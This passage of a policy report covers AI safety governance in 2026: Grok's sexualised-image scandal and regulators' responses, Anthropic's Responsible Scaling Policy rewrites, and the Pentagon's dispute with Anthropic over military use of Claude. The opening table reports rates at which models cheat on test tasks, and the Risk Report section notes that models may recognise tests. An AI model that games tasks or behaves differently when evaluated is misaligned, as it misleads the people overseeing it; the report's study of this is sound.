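| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 did badly on the test, but one of Google's models did worse and another did fairly well. Google does not share xAI's history of missed deadlines and permit disputes, so a company's general attitude to safety can't fully explain the results. The test has only 25 scenarios, and it measures cheating on tasks, which is a different failing from helping someone build a weapon.

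Haste may not be the main reason for xAI's poor record either. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" at the company and that Musk equated safety with censorship. This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with xAI's deliberate choice to sell an image generator with a "Spicy" mode and a voice mode called "Unhinged".

### The sexualised images of January 2026

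At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted some pictures of people in swimwear, so the total includes images that vary widely in seriousness.

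On 9 January xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned an unlawful capability into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Journalists kept finding ways around the restrictions.

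| Authority | Response in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and later restored access after receiving assurances |
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, and on 16 January ordered xAI to stop producing such images |
| European Commission | Opened formal proceedings on 26 January |
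| Irish Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry in February into the use of Europeans' personal data, including children's |

xAI tightened its rules twice within a week, during which two countries blocked Grok and Britain opened its investigation. The timing suggests that losing market access, meaning permission to sell in a country, worried the company more than complaints from the women in the pictures, who had been objecting for days. Its safety framework was little help, because it was written for catastrophic risks.

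### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, a week after the European Commission opened its case. Grok's legal troubles now also affected SpaceX's business, which includes launching American astronauts and selling satellite internet in 164 countries and territories. In an early version of its filing, SpaceX warned that inquiries into the images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether regulators could shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI.

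In the June version, SpaceX told investors that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried "heightened risks", including exploitative imagery and the loss of users or advertisers, and that new laws might force it to restrict such modes. Zeff and Dave (2026) report in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of the images. According to Moneywise, the filing also disclosed the lawsuit over the Southaven turbines.

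Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents because investors can sue over omissions, so the warnings are not admissions of wrongdoing. But they describe the risks of Grok's products more openly than xAI's safety framework does, and xAI faces no comparable penalty for leaving risks out of that framework.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, objected that the filing did not mention Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a series of departures.

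Investors had reason to care about the AI business, which in the first quarter of 2026 accounted for 17% of SpaceX's revenue and 76% of its capital spending, and lost $2.5 billion. But Musk's shares carry enough votes for him to decide any question put to shareholders, so investors who disliked "Spicy" mode could do little except sell their shares.

### Opposition to data centres elsewhere

Southaven is an extreme case of a common dispute. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice as much as now, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency expects AI to account for about three quarters of the increase. Residents near proposed sites worry about their electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. Earthjustice alone has taken on more than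 70 legal matters involving data centres.

Many local governments have sided with the residents. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre project called Project Blue, and St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. According to the research group Data Center Watch, local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. Most of that total was for delayed projects, which developers may still build at the original sites or in more welcoming counties.

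Polls also show little enthusiasm. In a 2025 survey by the news site Heatmap, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, about seven in ten opposed AI data centres in their own area. The questions differed, so the two results don't measure a trend, but developers can no longer assume that a town will welcome a data centre.

The companies have responded with financial commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to offset any rise in local electricity prices. In March seven companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres use, so that households would not have to.

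The pledge is voluntary, like most safety commitments, but states can make a pledge like this binding because they regulate electricity companies and can write its terms into the rates. Since 2025, large new data centres served by one Ohio utility have had to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. No comparable body can make a promise to test a model binding in this way.

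A pledge to protect household bills can also worsen air pollution, because the easiest way for a company to keep its costs off the public grid is to build its own power plant, as xAI did. Mary Rock, one of the NAACP's lawyers, told Earthjustice that the Southaven plant "can't be what bringing your own power looks like".

### Rules for buildings and rules for models

Local opposition has produced permit conditions, building bans and new electricity rates. None of these measures regulates how developers test models or when they release them, and the officials involved mostly lack the power to do so. A council can refuse a building because of its noise, and an air regulator can limit nitrogen oxides, but neither has authority over Grok's answers. California's SB 53, which covers safety frameworks, grew out of a separate campaign about catastrophic risks.

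Grok's images affected the law more directly. Within weeks, the British government announced that it would ban tools designed to undress people in pictures. Lawmakers knew what to prohibit because the victims were identifiable and the fault was clearly in the product.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect opposition to data centres with AI safety. In March 2026 they proposed a halt to the construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Their bill would use construction, which communities can block, as leverage to obtain rules on AI development, which they can't. Congress has not passed it. A town that objects only to noise and higher utility bills may also accept a data centre that is quieter and adds less to those bills, whatever model it trains.

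Opposition could still affect safety indirectly by slowing the supply of compute. That would help only if the delay applied to all developers and they used the extra time for safety work. When every developer has to wait for a permit, their positions relative to each other stay much the same. But if xAI keeps the months it gained and pays a fine it can easily afford, only the companies that waited will have been delayed. Rock suspects that other developers "are watching to see what xAI can get away with".

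## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

xAI published its safety framework late and gave itself an easy test. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, on 19 September 2023, and promised in it to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It hoped to start a race to the top, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise, partly because of what its rivals might do.

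### How the original policy worked

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began as a set of "if-then" commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. Each set of safeguards is called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It requires filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to specify them as its models came closer to needing them.

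Under the first version, Anthropic had to test its models every three months, or sooner if their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model's effective compute would still have to grow sixfold to reach a threshold, a margin that OpenAI's framework doesn't have. If a model was about to pass a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

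The promise always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened the exception greatly. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. This clause, which Anthropic put in a footnote, was much like the competitor clause that OpenAI adopted six months later.

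### Earlier loosening

The October 2024 version kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, though Anthropic described the new approach as "more flexible". In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it broke some of its own rules in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In one area its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and it dropped the requirement for a precise margin.

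Anthropic reported these lapses itself and judged that they had posed minimal risk. A three-day delay is trivial, and the company argued that the short interval had led to rushed tests. Still, in both cases it relaxed the rule it had failed to meet. The same version of the policy also made some rules stricter, for example by adding a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

The timing of the 14 May 2025 change is harder to defend. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Before the change, the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to stop all insiders except highly sophisticated employees working for a state. The new version did not require it to stop any sophisticated insider or any insider working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal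 it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the old one.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a complete rewrite. The table compares its main provisions with those in force just before it.

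| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the exception for careless rivals | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic must meet ASL-4 and higher standards, still largely undefined | Anthropic recommends standards for the whole industry and sets itself more modest ones |
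| Protection against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises to keep ASL-3 protections |
| AI that speeds up AI research | First threshold: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Only threshold: a model could compress two years of progress into one |
| Duty at that threshold | Publish a case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Pursue set safety goals and publish Risk Reports |
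| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |

The central change is that the policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, for instance, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that even users backed by powerful states could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, while the new one sets a lower standard that Anthropic will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

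No existing safeguard became weaker. Anthropic also added duties, including a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade itself on them in public. They vary in difficulty. One was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic had done by 2 April. Another was to build an automated system that could find ways around Anthropic's own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would reach this goal, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it did so on 6 October, almost three months early.

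Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. While a system card mostly describes one model, a Risk Report assesses the combined danger from all of the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains whether the benefits justify that danger. The August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that the company has missed. It also lists reasons this might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

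Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI research threshold, and its public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. Below that very high threshold, external review is optional. Williams and Freund say that in the meantime Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

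### When Anthropic would still delay

The remaining promises to delay are all in an appendix on competitors. The first three rows of the table summarise that appendix, and the last row follows from the first three.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
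| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and cannot make that argument | Nothing |

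If four companies, including Anthropic, are about to build highly capable models, and two of the others can show that theirs are safe but the third can't, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies. Anthropic is not alone in the lead, and one of its competitors is not careful. In unclear cases, which Anthropic expects to be common, it will use its best judgement.

The policy contains no promise to delay a model that is dangerous in some other way but does not count as "highly capable". If a model can help with biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain those protections.

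The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with the right to choose most of the board's members. But if a major reason for going ahead is that rivals' models already create the risk, so that Anthropic's would add relatively little, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

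This is a firmer check than the one on OpenAI's competitor clause, which the chief executive can invoke alone. But Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument about rivals played a "major role".

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, and only some concern competition. The first is that test results were ambiguous, whereas Anthropic had expected them to show clearly when a model passed a threshold. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the result was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

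Another reason for withdrawing the promise is that some of the promised safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

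Some of Anthropic's reasons concern competition. It had hoped that governments would require similar safeguards of all developers by the time the higher levels mattered, but it writes that policy moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. It argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

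Uncertainty about thresholds is a reason to improve the tests or to act early, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it applied ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out the risk. The RAND report shows that some safeguards are out of reach, but the old policy called for a pause in that case. Anthropic therefore needs the argument about competitors to explain why it should not pause. The difficulty of measuring risk adds to that argument, because a company that cannot prove its model is dangerous will have trouble persuading anyone else to stop.

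Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, went further than the official announcement. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready without a pause that could last for years. He also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgement, because concluding that a model had passed a threshold could trigger a very expensive response, which gave staff a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky knows the policy better than almost anyone, but he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal stake in the company's growth.

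In the race model, a leader cuts safety when its lead shrinks, but there is no good public measure of whether Anthropic's lead had shrunk before February 2026. It was gaining ground commercially, with fast-growing revenue. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a lone pause while careless rivals pressed on, had "not yet arisen". The promise had certainly become a greater burden, since the next step might have been a pause of years. This is also consistent with the model, because even a company with a steady lead could lose first place if keeping a promise delayed it by more than that lead. The new appendix resembles the model even more closely, because Anthropic promises to wait for a strong safety argument only while it has a significant lead.

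### Was it ever a binding promise?

Many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and some felt misled. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had told him that the policy bound the company in advance. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of this. He thought a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies, and he wished the original policy had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

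The documents support the critics more than they support Karnofsky. Anthropic was still using the words "public commitment" in May 2025, nine months before it withdrew the promise. The exception for careless rivals shows that the promise was conditional from October 2024, but Anthropic put the exception in a footnote and the commitment in the opening summary, so it could expect people to remember the commitment. Williams and Freund, who accept most of Anthropic's reasons, also say that it failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

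A second criticism is that the promise never constrained Anthropic if the company could withdraw it as soon as keeping it became burdensome. The timing partly supports this. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the first AI research threshold. The new policy abolished that threshold. However, reaching it would have required Anthropic only to explain how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models, not to pause, and the company had already promised reports on those risks for its most capable models. The more demanding requirements would have applied later, and Anthropic dropped them before any model had clearly triggered them.

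The promise changed what Anthropic did when complying took moderate effort. To meet ASL-3, the company developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which Karnofsky says took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. His is an insider's account, but Anthropic did put the safeguards into use. This work let the company keep releasing models. It is unknown whether the promise could also have made Anthropic stop, because the company withdrew it first.

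### Is an honest retreat better?

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, but came to defend it by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow in practice.

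This is a good argument against a hidden breach. It is less convincing against a real pause, because it rests on the assumption that a pause would do more harm than good. That depends on whether the companies that moved ahead would be less careful than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, which offers some support for the assumption, but that grade was only a C+.

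A pause might also have effects beyond the company's own models. Williams and Freund say it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a Risk Report admitting to high risk would attract far less attention. Karnofsky thought that in the politics of early 2026 a lone pause would instead make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He did not rule out ever pausing, and said he had a document on the circumstances that might justify it, but the document is private, so outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to it.

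Critics also feared that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause by the summer, but they were not necessarily following Anthropic. OpenAI had adopted its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, they thought it was doing less than it should by its own reasoning. Existing law did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing the promise, because SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks and Anthropic meets its duties under that law through a separate document.

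Version 3.0 came out in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic over military use of its models, so some suspected a connection. But the rewrite was too extensive to be a response to a few days of pressure, and Anthropic had set one of the Roadmap's goals by 19 February. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gave the dispute as a reason.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix on competitors does not require it. Anthropic said it had always been free to do so. The added sentence makes Anthropic's intentions clearer but does not oblige it to pause.

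The new version also redefined the AI research threshold, on which the promises to delay depend. "Two years of progress in one" could have meant that researchers were twice as productive or that AI was improving twice as fast. Anthropic chose the second standard, which is harder to meet because twice the effort does not usually produce twice the progress. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

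Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold now covers weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, rather than only far worse ones, but a model meets it only if it can take the place of a world-leading specialist. Previously, a model only had to give significant help.

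Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (8 July 2026) raised the AI research threshold again. Under version 3.1, progress met the threshold if it was at least twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Under version 3.4, it must also be at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI began to help. If that earlier record was 10 points a year, and progress without AI's help would since have slowed to 6, the threshold rises from 12 points a year to 20. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that steady progress is not a sign of it.

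Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance under version 3.0 to at least 200 people. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The company had presented this internal audience as a safeguard because employees can object if the public version hides too much. A smaller audience weakens that safeguard somewhat. In return, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version.

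These revisions made the remaining promises harder to trigger, but the threshold could still be met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where research is heading. The difference matters because the promises to delay apply to highly capable models that exist or are imminent. Even if Anthropic is about to build such a model, the promises apply only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close to doing so, or strong evidence that every competitor that is close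 is being careful.

Although Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, it paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he hopes to formalise the company's recent voluntary steps over time. Two days later Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its latest policy, so it could still end the pause whenever it chose.

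## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how its models may be used

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon was using market access to try to get restrictions removed, whereas Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a month earlier to make xAI restrict its product. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to cut it off from many other customers as well.

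### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes the terms. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

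Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model the Pentagon was already running. It had to trust the Pentagon to respect the contract, much as the public has to trust AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two objections. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection the company could drop once it was. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore allow much of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

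### The Pentagon's case

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered his department to put such a term in all its AI contracts. At the February meeting he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military.

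There is a good democratic argument for this position. Voters, Congress and the courts can restrain the military, and none of them chose Amodei. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The statement comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to President Trump.

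The Pentagon's best evidence is Under Secretary Emil Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. That requirement could go badly wrong in an emergency. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes media reports that this was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

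All this is a reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

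### What the label does and whom it bars

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could be used to spy on or disable its systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) describes it as a power the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced much broader measures on social media. In early March, Hegseth issued formal designations under two laws.

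| Measure | Whom it barred from what | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under a procurement law known as Section 3252 | Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems, directly or through contractors | Set aside by Lin |
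| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain, and contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work | In force |

Hegseth's post would have forced an aircraft manufacturer to stop using Claude even in its payroll department. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained in the spring that under the surviving designation, contractors may still use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Some may give it up anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

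Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this forecast while seeking a court order, and Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, before anyone could test it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) later reported that Anthropic said it had already lost billions. Lin's order describes smaller losses. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation.

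### Two courts and two explanations

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It filed one in Lin's court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the 2018 law sends challenges there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic.

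On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions are no defence. Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use, but it trains each new version. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company would use its control over training to stop Claude from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deceptive sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a threat.

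Because the two laws define the risk differently, both courts could be right about the law. They also disagree about the government's motive. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Michael's memo justifying the label gives some support to both explanations, since it lists Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ultimatum favours the D.C. Circuit's explanation, because Hegseth asked only that Anthropic accept the contract term. But Lin's explanation is more convincing for his attempt to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, which a contract disagreement hardly explains.

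Other companies should worry more about the D.C. Circuit's version, because a supplier can avoid retaliation for its speech by keeping quiet, but it cannot keep a restriction without refusing to remove it. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision.

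### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the excerpts it published let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" and mostly tie the limits to existing law and policy. xAI had accepted an all-lawful-uses standard days earlier. Google agreed to similar terms in April, according to the technology news site The Information.

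| Company | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law | Models may not independently direct weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Google | Models "should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | The same wording as for surveillance, with no right to veto lawful operations |
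| xAI | No limit made public | No limit made public |

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban such weapons. OpenAI's clause therefore permits some uses that Anthropic's prohibits. OpenAI said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits later by changing its policy.

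OpenAI added the surveillance limit in the table by amendment a few days after the announcement, when critics pointed out that the first version could allow the analysis of data that agencies had bought. Altman admitted that the hurried deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The company said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI argued that its practical protections were stronger than Anthropic's. It would run its models only in the cloud, which makes them harder to put in a drone, and it would keep its own safety software and staff with security clearances involved. If these protections work as described, OpenAI may notice a breach that Anthropic would have missed. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He runs a competing company and later apologised for the memo's tone, but outsiders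 can't check his claim or OpenAI's because the full contract and the system are secret.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep powerful AI models from the military, which used other suppliers. Unilateral commitments usually have this weakness. But the refusal may have had some effect on those suppliers' contracts, since OpenAI's and Google's both include wording on the two uses that Anthropic had made controversial.

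### Google's abandoned pledge on weapons

Google's restrictions once went further than Anthropic's. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law.

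Google's Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, came five months after the company dropped its broadest promise on military use. The timing suggests that Google wanted military business, but the company cited competition between countries, and the timing alone cannot show which reason mattered more. OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Because both companies had dropped their broadest promises before the Pentagon demanded anything, they could accept its terms in 2026 without publicly breaking their word.

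### Customers, staff and Congress

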